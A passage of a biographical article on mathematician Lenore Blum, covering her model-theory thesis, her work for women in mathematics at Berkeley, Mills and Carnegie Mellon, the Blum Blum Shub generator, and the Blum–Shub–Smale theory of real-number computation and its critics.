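# Lenore Blum: A Career from Real-Number Computation to Theories of Machine Consciousness

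## How did Lenore Blum become a mathematician, and what did she build at Mills College?

Lenore Blum (born in New York on 18 December 1942) is an American mathematician and computer scientist. Her best-known mathematical work, with Michael Shub and Stephen Smale, is a theory of computation over the real numbers. She founded the mathematics and computer science department at Mills College, a women's college in Oakland, California, and helped found the Association for Women in Mathematics. She began teaching at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1999 and resigned in 2018, alleging sexist management. Since then she has worked mainly with her husband, the computer scientist Manuel Blum, on a formal model of consciousness called the Conscious Turing Machine. They argue from this model that conscious artificial intelligence is inevitable.

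Most of the story of Blum's early years comes from her own account in *Accidental Activist* (Glazer, 2020), the first half of an interview for the *Berkeley Science Review*. She is the only source for several of the best scenes. Institutional records of her main posts and their dates mostly match her account, though they sometimes differ from one another by a year or so.

### From architecture to logic

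Blum's family moved to Caracas when she was nine. The local school put her back two grades, she asked to leave, and she spent a year riding buses around the city with her mother and sister. Blum says that her mother, a science teacher, did not teach her at home that year, although MacTutor's *Lenore Carol Blum*, a biography in the University of St Andrews's online archive, reports that she did. Blum then went to an American school that the oil companies ran. The first lesson there was on something like the Euclidean algorithm, a method for finding the largest number that divides two others, and she dates her love of mathematics to that day. She finished high school at barely 16. Her mathematics teacher, a missionary who she suspects knew little beyond Euclid, told her that the best work in the field was 2,000 years old, so she decided to study architecture.

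MIT rejected Blum in 1959. As she remembers it, the letter said that all freshmen had to live on campus and that there were only 20 beds for women. She went instead to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon, where she found that young architects spent their days drafting other people's plans. In her second year she went from office to office asking to transfer into mathematics. Everyone refused until she asked Alan Perlis, who put her straight into an experimental programming course. The course used an IBM 650 computer in the basement of the business school, and the computer also graded the homework. The IEEE Computer Society's *Alan J. Perlis* lists him as director of the Computation Center and, from 1960, chairman of mathematics. According to the IT History Society, he received the first Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1966.

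The award is named after Alan Turing, the English mathematician who in 1936 described what we now call a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer. A head moves along a tape of squares, each of which holds a symbol such as 0 or 1. At every step, the symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine, through a finite table of rules, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With enough tape and time, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a modern digital computer can, so a theorem about what Turing machines cannot do applies to every such computer. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question *decidable* if some machine answers it correctly for every input in finitely many steps. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable, but Turing's work established that "Will this program ever stop?" is not. Theoretical computer science, the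 branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute and how much time and memory they need, grew out of results of this kind in logic. Blum encountered the practical side of computing first, when she wrote machine code for Perlis, and the logic some years later.

In 1961 she married Manuel Blum, then a student at MIT, and moved to Boston. She transferred to Simmons, a women's college, which awarded her bachelor's degree in 1963. The mathematics there was too easy for her, and a teacher arranged for Simmons to pay for her to attend MIT as a special student. She took a year of abstract algebra with Isadore Singer, one of the leading mathematicians at MIT, and found it was the course she had been looking for. Then she applied to MIT's doctoral programme. By her account, the head of the department handed her a list of other schools and told her, "MIT is not a place for women." That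 Saturday, at a faculty party, Singer heard colleagues joking about the girl who had applied, asked her name, and told them she was the best student in his class. MIT accepted her the next day. MacTutor confirms the string of earlier rejections, but she is the only source for the interview and the party.

Her first adviser was the number theorist Kenkichi Iwasawa, who left for Princeton just as she began her thesis. As she recalls in Simmons University's *Cultivating Community*, Princeton admitted no women to its mathematics PhD until 1968, so only his male students could follow him. Blum stayed at MIT and became the main teaching assistant for a new course on model theory, a branch of logic that had just begun to produce striking results about algebra and number theory. Few people at MIT knew both subjects. Gerald Sacks, a logician new to the faculty, asked her to become his student.

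### The thesis

MIT's library holds the outcome, Blum's *Generalized algebraic theories* (1968), with Sacks as adviser. (MacTutor has "Structures" in place of "theories", which is a slip.)

Model theory is the branch of logic that studies mathematical structures through the sentences true in them. These sentences are written in a fixed formal language with phrases like "for every x" and "there is an x". For example, "there is an x with x² + 1 = 0" is false in the real numbers but true in the complex numbers, so it distinguishes the two. Model theorists study how much a list of axioms determines about the structures that satisfy it. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in the language, either the sentence or its negation follows from the axioms. A complete theory is also decidable if a machine can list its axioms, because the machine can work through all possible proofs until it reaches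 a given sentence or its negation, and completeness guarantees that it will reach one of them.

Blum's structures were differential fields. A field is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A differential field has one more operation, written here with a prime, that obeys two rules from calculus:

(x + y)′ = x′ + y′ and (xy)′ = x′y + xy′.

The quotients of polynomials in a variable t, with ordinary differentiation, form a differential field. The system y′ = y, y ≠ 0 has no solution in this field. If y were p/q for polynomials p and q, then p′q − pq′ would equal pq, but the left side has lower degree than the right because differentiating a polynomial lowers its degree. The exponential function solves the system, but one has to enlarge the field to include it, much as one enlarges the real numbers to include a square root of −1. A differentially closed field needs no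 further enlarging of this sort.

The logician Abraham Robinson had made that idea precise in 1959. He required that if a finite system of polynomial differential equations, in any number of unknowns, has a solution in some larger differential field, it also has one in the field itself. He proved that the theory of such fields, which all have characteristic zero (adding 1 to itself never gives 0), is complete and decidable. Marker (2019), in *50 Years of DCF*, describes Robinson's axioms as "quite difficult", since they drew on an elaborate earlier theory of differential ideals.

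Blum cut the test down to one unknown. A differential polynomial is an expression built from y, y′, y″ and so on, together with elements of the field, by addition and multiplication. Its order is the highest derivative that occurs in it: y″ + y has order 2, y has order 0, and by convention a constant has order −1. Her axioms, as Marker (2000), in *Model Theory of Differential Fields*, sets them out, come to this:

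A differential field is differentially closed if, for any differential polynomials f and g in one unknown, with g nonzero and f of higher order than g, the field contains an element a with f(a) = 0 and g(a) ≠ 0.

For the example, let f be y′ − y, which has order 1, and let g be y, which has order 0. The axiom then guarantees a nonzero element equal to its own derivative. With f = y² + 1 and g = 1, it guarantees a square root of −1, and in the same way every nonconstant ordinary polynomial has a root. Without the condition on the orders, f and g could both be y′ − y, and some element would have to make that expression both zero and nonzero, which is impossible.

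Blum used these axioms to prove quantifier elimination, which means that in a differentially closed field every statement is equivalent to one without "there is" or "for every". For example, the statement "there is a nonzero y with y′ = ay and y′ = by" is equivalent to "a = b". Any such y gives ay = by, and hence a = b because y is nonzero. Conversely, if a = b, the axioms guarantee a solution. Quantifier elimination implies that the axioms are complete, meaning that a sentence without parameters has the same truth value in every differentially closed field. Such a sentence is equivalent to one without quantifiers, which involves only the rational numbers, and every differentially closed field contains these with derivative zero. Blum also showed that the fields that pass her one-variable test are exactly Robinson's.

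The gain was partly convenience, since Robinson had already shown that the theory was complete and decidable. But simple axioms and quantifier elimination also let mathematicians apply the rest of model theory to the subject. Marker (2020), in *Model Theory of Differential Closures*, credits Blum with then showing that the theory is ω-stable. Roughly, this means that over a countable differential field there are only countably many complete descriptions that an element could satisfy. General theorems of Michael Morley and Saharon Shelah then imply that every differential field has a differential closure, which is unique up to relabelling and fits inside every differentially closed field containing the original. Ellis Kolchin, a founder of differential algebra, later gave a more algebraic proof. Sacks came to regard the theory as "the least misleading example" of its kind, and Martin Pizarro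 repeats that judgement in a recent survey.

The best-known application came in the 1990s, when Ehud Hrushovski proved the Mordell–Lang conjecture for function fields in characteristic zero. For groups whose points are the solutions of polynomial equations, the conjecture restricts how a smaller set of solutions can meet certain subgroups. Hrushovski put a derivation on the field and worked inside a differentially closed one. Blum's work provided the groundwork, but his proof also needed a good deal of theory that did not exist in 1968. According to MacTutor, her results did not become accessible until 1977, when she published a survey of them.

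### Berkeley and the Association for Women in Mathematics

Blum had a postdoctoral fellowship that she could take anywhere, and she chose the University of California at Berkeley, largely because of Julia Robinson (no relation to Abraham). Robinson's work connected logic and number theory, and Blum had kept her paper on the decision problem for fields on her desk while working on her thesis. When Blum arrived, she learned that Robinson had no regular post there. The department occasionally asked Robinson to teach when it needed help, and it offered her a permanent position only in 1976, after the National Academy of Sciences had elected her.

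Soon afterwards Abraham Robinson offered Blum an assistant professorship at Yale, in a letter pictured with Glazer's interview. By her account, it would have been one of the first tenure-track posts for a woman in a major American mathematics department. She turned it down because Manuel already had tenure at Berkeley, in electrical engineering and computer science, and they had a two-year-old son. Berkeley's mathematics chair and vice-chair had also told her that the lectureship they were offering was comparable. It was not, and Berkeley did not renew it after two years.

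Blum's own account of the department's motives gives two explanations, which are hard to separate. She recalls that the department had not hired a woman into a regular position for 20 or 30 years. She also says that its logicians prized set theory and looked down on logic applied to algebra. Her best evidence for this second explanation is that Stephen Cook, who later founded the theory of NP-completeness (the study of the hardest problems among those whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly), failed to get tenure in the same department at about the same time and left for Toronto. Her field may well have counted against her, but the department also would not give Julia Robinson a post, so it was hardly judging women on their mathematics alone.

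In 1971 three Berkeley mathematicians, including Smale, asked Blum to speak about women in mathematics at a colloquium they were running on mathematics and social responsibility. She said she knew nothing about the subject and instead organized a panel with a historian, a psychologist who had studied women mathematicians, and the statistician Elizabeth Scott. Scott had co-written a report on academic women at Berkeley, which Blum calls the first thing she had read that made sense of what was happening. The room was packed, and Julia Robinson sat in front. In *An Accidental Activist*, the second half of her interview with Glazer (2020), Blum says that people on the West Coast then assumed she was the expert, and women graduate students began to gather around her.

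The Association for Women in Mathematics began in January of the same year, at the joint mathematics meeting in Atlantic City. According to MacTutor's *Association for Women in Mathematics*, 3,513 people attended and no woman gave a one-hour talk. At the end of a session, Joanne Darken, an instructor at Temple University, suggested that the women in the room stay behind, and Mary Gray of American University took the lead in organising them. MacTutor places Blum among them as a graduate student at the University of Maryland, but that cannot be right, since she already had her doctorate and was living in Berkeley. The Maryland student was Judy Green, whose memories of the meeting Blum printed in her 1991 history of the Association in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

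Simmons University's *Lenore Blum* uses the term "co-founder" rather loosely when it describes her role in the Association. Blum herself speaks of becoming active in the "newly formed" Association and starting its Bay Area chapter by the following year. The Association's own profile, in *Janet Norwood, Nancy Kopell, and Lenore Blum*, calls her "instrumental in the founding". She was its third president, from 1975 to 1978 according to the Association and the International Mathematical Union, though MacTutor gives 1979 as the end of her term. In those years the Association used the national meetings to present women's work, with talks in 1976 on Sophie Germain, Sofya Kovalevskaya and Emmy Noether and sessions in 1978 on Black women in mathematics. By 1981 it had over 1,000 members in sixteen countries.

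### Mills College

Mills hired Blum in 1973 to fill in for someone on leave. She designed a course called "Demystifying Mathematics" and advertised it around campus with pictures of the Alexander horned sphere, a famously strange surface from topology. In exchange, she had to teach "College Algebra", a required course that repeated high-school material and did not lead to further courses. After noticing that "College Algebra" had five times as many students as her own course, she threw away its textbook and syllabus and taught it so that students of any background could move on quickly to calculus.

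Her reasoning relied on a 1973 study by Lucy Sells, then a graduate student at Berkeley. Blum reports that only 8 percent of the women entering the university had enough high-school mathematics to take calculus, compared with 57 percent of the men. High schools required only two years of mathematics, and parents and counsellors told girls not to risk a good record by taking a third. Blum thought women lacked mathematical training, whereas many campaigners of the time talked about "math anxiety" and asked women how they felt about the subject. If she was right, a fast college-level route into calculus would help more than remedial classes or discussion, and it would open economics and psychology to women as well as the sciences.

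Blum proposed a joint major in mathematics and computer science in a white paper, and the college's fundraisers won money for it from the San Francisco Foundation. She told Glazer that Mills then fired her because the dean thought she was turning the place into a technological school. Board members from Stanford had liked the plan, and the college promptly offered her a new department to run. When she told the story to Simmons, she mentioned some grumbling on campus about a technical school but not the firing. She dates the new department to 1973. MacTutor says 1974, and Mills gave her an honorary doctorate in June 1999 to mark the department's 25th anniversary, which also suggests 1974. No other women's college had a computer science programme at that time. She led the department, alone or jointly, for 13 years, and in 1979 became the first holder of an endowed chair, the Letts-Villard.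 Agnes Scott College's biography of her reports that more and more women at Mills were encouraged to go into science and other fields heavy in mathematics, but doesn't say how many did.

Blum also wanted to reach girls before they dropped mathematics. With Nancy Kreinberg, who ran an after-school programme called Math for Girls at Berkeley's Lawrence Hall of Science, she set up the Math/Science Network. Its Expanding Your Horizons conferences gave girls in middle and high school hands-on activities, career information and a chance to meet women working in science. Blum dates the Network to 1974, while the International Mathematical Union dates both the Network and the conferences to 1975. Blum received PAESMEM, the US presidential award for mentoring in science, for 2004, and her official PAESMEM biography traces the conferences to her work at Mills from 1973.

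The figures for the conferences' reach differ more than the dates do. The award biography gives the number as "thousands of young women", while Blum said in 2020 that it was close to a million girls. Fifteen more years of conferences might explain some of the gap, but no published count supports her round number. Attendance would be weak evidence of an effect in any case, because girls who sign up for a science conference may already like science. Finding out whether the conferences changed anybody's path would require comparing girls who went with similar girls who did not. Blum's evidence is anecdotal. Some of her later students at Carnegie Mellon told her that they had been to one of the conferences, as had their mothers before them.

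All this left less time for research, and she admits that the organising took over much of her life. The main exception is a 1975 paper with Manuel on inductive inference, which means getting from examples to a general rule. They used a model that E. M. Gold had proposed in 1967. A machine receives the values of an unknown function one at a time and, as they arrive, guesses programs that might compute the function. Given that 0 goes to 0 and 1 to 1, it might guess f(x) = x. If it then receives the information that 2 goes to 4, it has to drop that guess and might try x² instead. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct program, although it can never confirm that they have, since the next value may break the pattern. The Blums studied *reliable* machines, which never settle on a wrong program. They worked out exactly which sets of functions a machine can learn if it has to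 be reliable on every function, including those that are undefined for some inputs. Agnes Scott College describes the paper as a proposal for computers that learn from examples as small children do. That oversells it a little, because the theorems establish what a machine could learn in principle, and success in Gold's model may come arbitrarily late.

Blum returned to full-time research through her committee work. She had helped the National Science Foundation design Visiting Professorships for Women, a programme that paid women at smaller teaching colleges to spend a year at a research centre. Shub, who didn't know she had helped design it, phoned to tell her she would be perfect for it. She won an award in 1983 and went to New York to work with him, and later with Smale, on computation over the real numbers. Some time afterwards, a new president of Mills remarked that Blum was doing lots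 of research and asked what she was now doing for the college. Blum resigned her tenured post and in 1988 joined the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley.

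## What is the theory of computation over the real numbers, and how well has it held up?

Michael Shub, whom Blum joined in New York, was a former student of Stephen Smale's. Both men studied dynamical systems, following what happens to a point when the same rule is applied to it repeatedly. Blum and Shub began collaborating before her 1983 award, which MacTutor gives as the starting point. In September 1982, while she was still teaching at Mills, a journal received a paper she had written with Shub and her husband Manuel. The paper introduced a well-known piece of cryptography that bears her name, though it did not concern real numbers.

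### The Blum Blum Shub generator

Blum, Blum and Shub (1986), in *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, wanted a rule that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no efficient program can predict. They take two prime numbers, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and multiply them to get a modulus N. The generator squares the seed, keeps the remainder on division by N, squares that, and so on. Each remainder yields one bit, 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 11 × 23 = 253 and seed 3, the run begins like this:

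| Number | Its square | Remainder on division by 253 | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 81 | 81 | 1 |
| 81 | 6,561 | 236 | 0 |
| 236 | 55,696 | 36 | 0 |
| 36 | 1,296 | 31 | 1 |
| 31 | 961 | 202 | 0 |

This toy version gets back to 3 after 20 squarings. Serious use needs primes hundreds of digits long.

The paper compares the generator with an older one that outputs the digits of a fraction 1/P. Those digits can have a long cycle and look well mixed, but they are easy to predict. For example, a short calculation recovers 503, and therefore the whole sequence, from the six digits 433399 in the middle of the decimal expansion of 1/503.

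To see why squaring is safer, suppose that an eavesdropper knows N = 253, has the number 9, and wants the previous bit. Modulo 253, 9 has four square roots: 3, 118, 135 and 250. The generator passes only through numbers that are themselves squares modulo 253, and only 3 qualifies (16² = 256, which leaves 3). A quick test eliminates 118 and 135, but it cannot separate 3 from 250. Since 3 and 250 sum to 253, one is odd and the other even, so guessing the previous bit means guessing which of the two is a square. Blum and her co-authors proved that a program that predicted the bits even slightly better than chance could also distinguish squares from non-squares that pass the quick test. By repeating the process on disguised copies of the same number, it could do so almost without error.

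The original proof therefore assumes that no efficient program can recognise squares in this way without knowing the two primes. Cryptographers call this the quadratic residuosity assumption. Anyone who can factor N can recognise squares, but nobody had proved the converse, so it would be safer to assume only that factoring is hard. The three switched to this weaker assumption in a note added just before publication, relying on a 1984 theorem by Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr.

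### A machine for real numbers

The generator works with whole numbers, and its proof uses ordinary Turing machines. Blum's larger project with Shub and Smale began with a complaint about those machines. The standard example of a numerical algorithm is Newton's method, which looks for a zero of a function f by repeatedly replacing a guess x with x − f(x)/f′(x). Blum (2004) points out in *Computing over the Reals* that textbooks on numerical analysis explain Newton's method without mentioning Turing machines, while textbooks on the theory of algorithms do the reverse.

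A Turing machine would have to run the method on strings of bits, which hides its simple algebra. Theoretical computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of the input in bits, which is also the wrong measure here. Changing an input from 1 to 1 + 1/2ⁿ barely changes its value but lengthens it from 1 bit to n + 1 bits. An algorithm could therefore take far longer on the second number than on the first and still count as efficient.

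Blum, Shub and Smale (1989), in *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers*, proposed a machine that stores each real number as a single unit. Its program is a finite flowchart. An input node loads the numbers, and arithmetic nodes apply polynomials or quotients of polynomials to them. Comparison nodes test whether a value is negative and branch accordingly, and output nodes stop the machine and return the result. Another kind of node moves numbers in memory so that a single program can handle inputs of any length. Each visit to a node takes one unit of time, however large or complicated the numbers are. Replacing the real numbers with just 0 and 1, with arithmetic modulo 2, gives Turing's theory.

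Newton's method for √2 uses f(x) = x² − 2, and the rule simplifies to

x → (x + 2/x)/2.

The flowchart is a loop. A comparison node checks whether x² is within 1/1000 of 2. If so, the machine outputs x, and if not, an arithmetic node applies the rule and the machine returns to the comparison. Starting from 1, the machine computes 3/2, then 17/12, then 577/408, whose square exceeds 2 by only 1/166,464. It then outputs 577/408 and stops, having visited nine nodes.

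The machine approximates the square root, and no machine can compute it exactly for every positive number a. If one did, it would follow the same path through its flowchart for all inputs in some interval, so its output there would be a single quotient of polynomials p(a)/q(a), with p(a)² = a·q(a)². This is impossible because the left side has even degree and the right side has odd degree.

### The Mandelbrot set

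The physicist Roger Penrose asked in 1989 whether the Mandelbrot set might be undecidable. The set consists of the complex numbers c for which the sequence c, c² + c, (c² + c)² + c, … stays bounded. Turing's theory doesn't apply to the question directly, because a point in the plane generally has infinitely many digits, which a Turing machine would never finish reading. The question does make sense in the real-number model, and Blum and Smale answered it in the early 1990s.

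It is easy to build a machine that halts on exactly the points outside the set. The machine computes the terms of the sequence and stops when one leaves the circle of radius 2, since the sequence can't stay bounded after that. Deciding the set also requires a machine that halts on exactly the points inside. Blum's outline of the proof that no such machine exists goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose such a machine exists. Every computation that halts follows a finite path through the flowchart. Along the path the machine only does arithmetic on the two coordinates of c and compares the results with zero, so a finite list of polynomial conditions picks out the points that take that path.
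2. There are finitely many paths of each length, and so only countably many in all. The Mandelbrot set would then be a countable union of pieces cut out by polynomial conditions.
3. The edge of each piece consists of finitely many points and smooth arcs, so its dimension is at most 1. The Mandelbrot set contains its own boundary, so every boundary point lies in some piece. It cannot lie in the interior of that piece, because then it would be in the interior of the whole set. The boundary of the Mandelbrot set therefore lies within countably many edges, and it too has dimension at most 1.
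4. But Mitsuhiro Shishikura proved in 1991 that this boundary has Hausdorff dimension 2. Hausdorff dimension measures how thoroughly a set fills the space around it. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled disc has dimension 2, so the boundary is as crinkled as anything in the plane can be.

The 1989 paper already included results of this kind for Julia sets, the sets of starting points from which repeatedly applying a rule gives chaotic behaviour. For example, no machine can decide which starting points belong to the Julia set of Newton's method when the method is applied to a polynomial with at least three different roots.

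### NP-completeness over the reals

In computer science, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin found the first example, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to "true" or "false". Whether P equals NP became the field's central question.

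Blum, Shub and Smale carried these definitions over to their machines. They measured the length of an input by how many real numbers it contains, and they allowed a proposed solution to be a list of real numbers. Their main theorem is that it is NP-complete over the reals to decide whether a polynomial of degree at most 4, in any number of variables, has a real zero.

A proposed zero is easy to check by substitution. Converting every other NP problem into this one is harder. For a given input, Blum, Shub and Smale write equations that require the checking machine to start correctly, each step to follow from the last, and the final output to be "yes". The unknowns are the proposed solution and the contents of the machine at every step. The equations have a real solution exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

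They then bring the degrees down. The equation x³ = 2, for example, becomes two quadratic equations if one adds an unknown t:

t − x² = 0 and tx − 2 = 0.

A system of quadratics becomes a single equation when one adds the squares:

(t − x²)² + (tx − 2)² = 0.

A sum of squares of real numbers is zero only if every number is zero, so this equation has the same real solutions as the pair. Its degree is 4. The trick fails for complex numbers, where 1² + i² = 0 although neither term is zero.

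A machine cannot try every real number in turn, so it was not obvious that NP problems over the reals were decidable. The theorem implies that they are, because Alfred Tarski had shown how to decide whether polynomial equations have real solutions. Later methods do this in exponential time. Blum, Shub and Smale asked whether P equals NP over the reals, and in 2004 Blum still listed the question as unanswered. The computer scientist Richard Karp doubted that the real, complex and classical versions of the question had much to do with each other. But the complex and classical versions are connected, because if P equals NP over the complex numbers, ordinary computers that can make random choices could solve every classical NP problem quickly, with a negligible chance of error.

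The three authors and Felipe Cucker collected the theory in a textbook, *Complexity and Real Computation* (1998).

### The objections

The theory had critics from early on, and Blum was still answering them in 2010. She gave an address that year, which the Joint Mathematics Meetings announced in *Blum to Speak on The Real Computation Controversy* with the subtitle "Is it real?"

The most obvious objection is that no physical device stores exact real numbers. Telepolis' *Computing the Uncomputable*, which describes a similar machine for √2, notes that real hardware would have to do arithmetic without any error. A Turing machine's endless tape is just as unphysical, but that seems to me to only partly answer the objection. A Turing computation that halts uses a finite stretch of tape, so a big enough computer can reproduce it exactly, whereas a single step of a real-number machine may involve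 infinitely many digits.

Infinitely many digits can also hold infinitely much information, as Blum, Shub and Smale themselves show. For any set S of positive whole numbers, let s be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if n is in S and 0 if it is not. A machine with s built into its program can read off the digits. It doubles s. If the result is at least 1, it records a 1 and subtracts 1; otherwise it records a 0. It then repeats these steps with the number that remains. If S lists the computer programs that eventually stop, the machine solves the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do, but only because someone has written all the answers into its program. The usual remedy is to allow no built-in constants except 0 and 1. Over the complex numbers, Blum and her co-authors proved that constants make no difference to whether P equals NP.

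The model counts each operation as one step, however large the numbers are. A machine can therefore square a number repeatedly to get one with exponentially many digits in a few steps, then operate on all those digits at once. The model limits what a machine can gain this way by not allowing it to round down to a whole number in a single step. With that operation, machines could factor integers in polynomial time.

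The Mandelbrot theorem is correct, but a further objection is that undecidability in this sense is poor evidence of the set's special intricacy. Even the simple curve y = eˣ is undecidable. If a machine could decide which points lie on it, the curve would be a countable union of polynomial pieces, just as in the Mandelbrot proof. One of those pieces would have to contain a whole arc, and some nonzero polynomial in x and y would vanish along it. The exponential function satisfies no such equation on any interval. The 1989 paper suggests adding nodes for limits and other useful functions. A node for eˣ would make this curve decidable, but decidability would then depend on which functions one decides to include.

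Computable analysis, the main rival, avoids the difficulty by working with approximations. A machine may ask for as many digits of its input as it likes, and must produce its output to any accuracy the user requests. Mark Braverman and Stephen Cook set out this approach in *Computing over the reals* (2006). Baldwin (2006) recommended their comparison of the two models in *computing over the reals*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. In the approximate model, a set is computable if a program can draw it at any resolution, with some leeway for pixels near the edge. The curve y = eˣ easily meets this definition. For the Mandelbrot set, the question becomes whether a program can draw it with guaranteed accuracy. The familiar pictures don't settle that, because a point that has stayed inside the circle for a million steps may still escape later. Blum and Smale's theorem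 doesn't address this question, so the two approaches do not contradict each other. A limitation of the approximate model is that a machine cannot always tell whether a number is exactly zero.

In *computing over the reals*, part of the same discussion, Tait objected to Blum's picture of two traditions, one assuming discrete symbols and the other continuity. He argued that Turing did not assume discreteness but arrived at it by analysing what a person does when calculating mechanically. This is a good argument against treating the real-number machine as an account of computation equal to Turing's, but it has less force against using the machine to study numerical algorithms.

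### Turing's other paper

Blum's best reply comes from Turing himself. In 1948 he published a paper on solving systems of linear equations, in which he measured work by counting additions, multiplications and other operations on numbers, much as her model does. According to Bueler (2013), in *Review of Turing (1948)*, he was mainly worried by a prediction that rounding errors would grow exponentially, so that 1,000 equations would need 600 extra digits. Turing, in *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes*, found that the errors were usually moderate. When they are not, the equations themselves are often to blame. He gave this pair:

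1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7
−0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2

If one replaces the first equation by the second plus a hundredth of the first, the solution stays the same, about x = 1.83 and y = 0.15:

−0.786x + 1.709y = −1.173
−0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2

But rounding the new equation to two decimal places moves the solution to x = 2.52 and y = 0.48. Changing the first equation of the original pair by the same small amounts moves the solution by less than 0.01.

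Turing called the second pair ill-conditioned. For a system with matrix A, the condition number is

κ(A) = ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖,

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. It measures how much a small relative error in the data can grow in the solution, and its logarithm to base 10 is roughly the number of decimal digits that one can lose. The original pair has a condition number of about 1.2 and the altered pair one of about 228, a loss of more than two digits.

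Blum proposes the logarithm of the condition number as a replacement for length in bits. One designs an algorithm as if arithmetic were exact, then works out how much precision it needs on a given input. Her example is linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. James Renegar defined a condition number for such problems in 1995 and gave an algorithm whose number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem, the logarithm of the condition number and the number of correct digits required. Cucker and Javier Peña then accounted for rounding errors and obtained a similar bound on the number of bit operations.

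Adding round-off errors and condition numbers to the theory answers much of the objection to exact real numbers, at least when the aim is an approximate answer. This was part of the plan from the start, since the 1989 paper ends by calling for it. It helps less with the theorems about decidability, which depend on getting the right answer for every point, including points exactly on a boundary, where no finite precision is enough.

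### Where the theory is used now

The theory's most active descendant concerns ordinary computers. The class ∃ℝ, pronounced "exists R", contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients have a real solution. The coefficients are whole numbers so that a Turing machine can read the input. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) traces ∃ℝ to two independent sources, the Blum–Shub–Smale model and work on geometric arrangements by Nikolai Mnëv and Peter Shor. In terms of the model, ∃ℝ is NP over the reals restricted to inputs of 0s and 1s and to programs with no constants other than 0 and 1. The restriction on programs also rules out the trick of hiding answers in a constant.

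A typical member is the art gallery problem, the problem of finding the fewest guards who can together watch every point of a gallery with straight walls. The guards may have to stand at points whose real coordinates are awkward to write down, so it is unclear how to give a solution that a computer could check quickly. For decades nobody could show that the problem was in NP. Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow explained why by proving it complete for ∃ℝ, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. Schaefer and colleagues list many more such problems, including drawing graphs with few crossings and problems in game theory and machine learning.

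∃ℝ contains NP, and John Canny showed in 1988 that a Turing machine can solve every problem in ∃ℝ using a polynomial amount of memory. His result also limits what cheating with huge numbers can achieve in this setting. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (February 2025) uses real-number machines to extend several facts known for NP to ∃ℝ. It relies on the fact that there are only countably many of these machines once arbitrary constants are removed. When the paper appeared, it was still unknown exactly where ∃ℝ lies between NP and the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

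## What did she do at Carnegie Mellon, and why did she resign?

Blum was deputy director of the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley, then spent two years in Hong Kong working on the textbook *Complexity and Real Computation*. In 1999 she became a Distinguished Career Professor of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon, where Alan Perlis had let her into his programming course almost forty years earlier. Manuel joined the same faculty, where their son Avrim already taught.

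### Women@SCS

In the 1990s, only 7 percent of computer science majors at Carnegie Mellon were women, according to an NPR report (Sydell, 2017). Between 1995 and 1999, two researchers at the university, Jane Margolis and Allan Fisher, interviewed students to find out why. They found that the men were often fascinated by programming and the computer itself, while the women more often saw the computer as a tool for doing something else. They suggested teaching the subject more through its applications, an approach then popular with people who wanted more women in computing.

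In CNNMoney's *What pipeline problem?* (2016), Blum recalls that there was serious talk of redesigning the courses when she arrived at Carnegie Mellon. She opposed the idea, replying, "You change the culture – not the curriculum." In SciLogs' *Women in Computer Science 1/2*, she dismisses the applied version of the courses as "pink color computer science".

Blum thought the shortage of women perpetuated itself. A man stuck on his homework at midnight could ask his roommate, who might well be taking the same course, and older students told him which classes to take and which companies were hiring. A woman in the same class had few other women to ask, and inviting a male classmate over at midnight was, as Blum put it in remarks published by Computing at School, "not so easy to do". This made the degree harder and lonelier for her than for a man of the same ability. Other women then had less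 reason to choose the subject, so the next class had few women too.

This argument does not depend on what women find interesting. If it is right, more applied courses would not address the main problem, and the school should instead deliberately give women what the men were getting by accident. Blum started Women@SCS (for School of Computer Science) in 1999 to do that. It paired first-year women with older students, arranged lunches with women on the faculty, and ran workshops on interviews and public speaking. SciLogs' *Women in Computer Science 2/2* describes a student advisory council that organized most of the activity and gave its members practice in leading. Blum wanted faculty involvement and school funding because a group run only by students loses knowledge whenever a class graduates. Carol Frieze, her doctoral student, became the director.

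Blum also thought applied courses might do harm. Blum and Frieze (2005) warned in their paper *In a More Balanced Computer Science Environment, Similarity is the Difference* that designing courses around women's supposed tastes could reinforce the stereotype. To see whether these tastes were real, they asked students about to graduate questions adapted from the Margolis and Fisher study. They interviewed 17 of the 24 women and 16 of the 129 men in the class of 2002, then 32 of the 52 women and 23 of the 104 men in the class of 2004.

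The old contrast had largely disappeared. Nearly all the students, men and women, treated programming as one interest among several and the computer as a tool for other purposes. Some women loved to program, and one described spending a whole day at it without eating or sleeping, though she didn't want to do it for the rest of her life. Most of the women had also gained confidence by their final year, whereas the earlier study had found that women lost it.

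These interviews are good evidence that the differences Margolis and Fisher found were not fixed. They are weaker evidence that Women@SCS had an effect, because the university had changed its admissions criteria in the meantime. Blum and Frieze attribute much of the earlier contrast to the old criteria, which favoured teenage programmers. By the same reasoning, the new criteria may have produced the similarity. Blum and Frieze were also running the programme they were studying, and in 2002 they heard from only one man in eight.

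Blum's presidential mentoring award, presented in 2005, recognised her efforts with girls and women in technical fields.

### What raised the numbers

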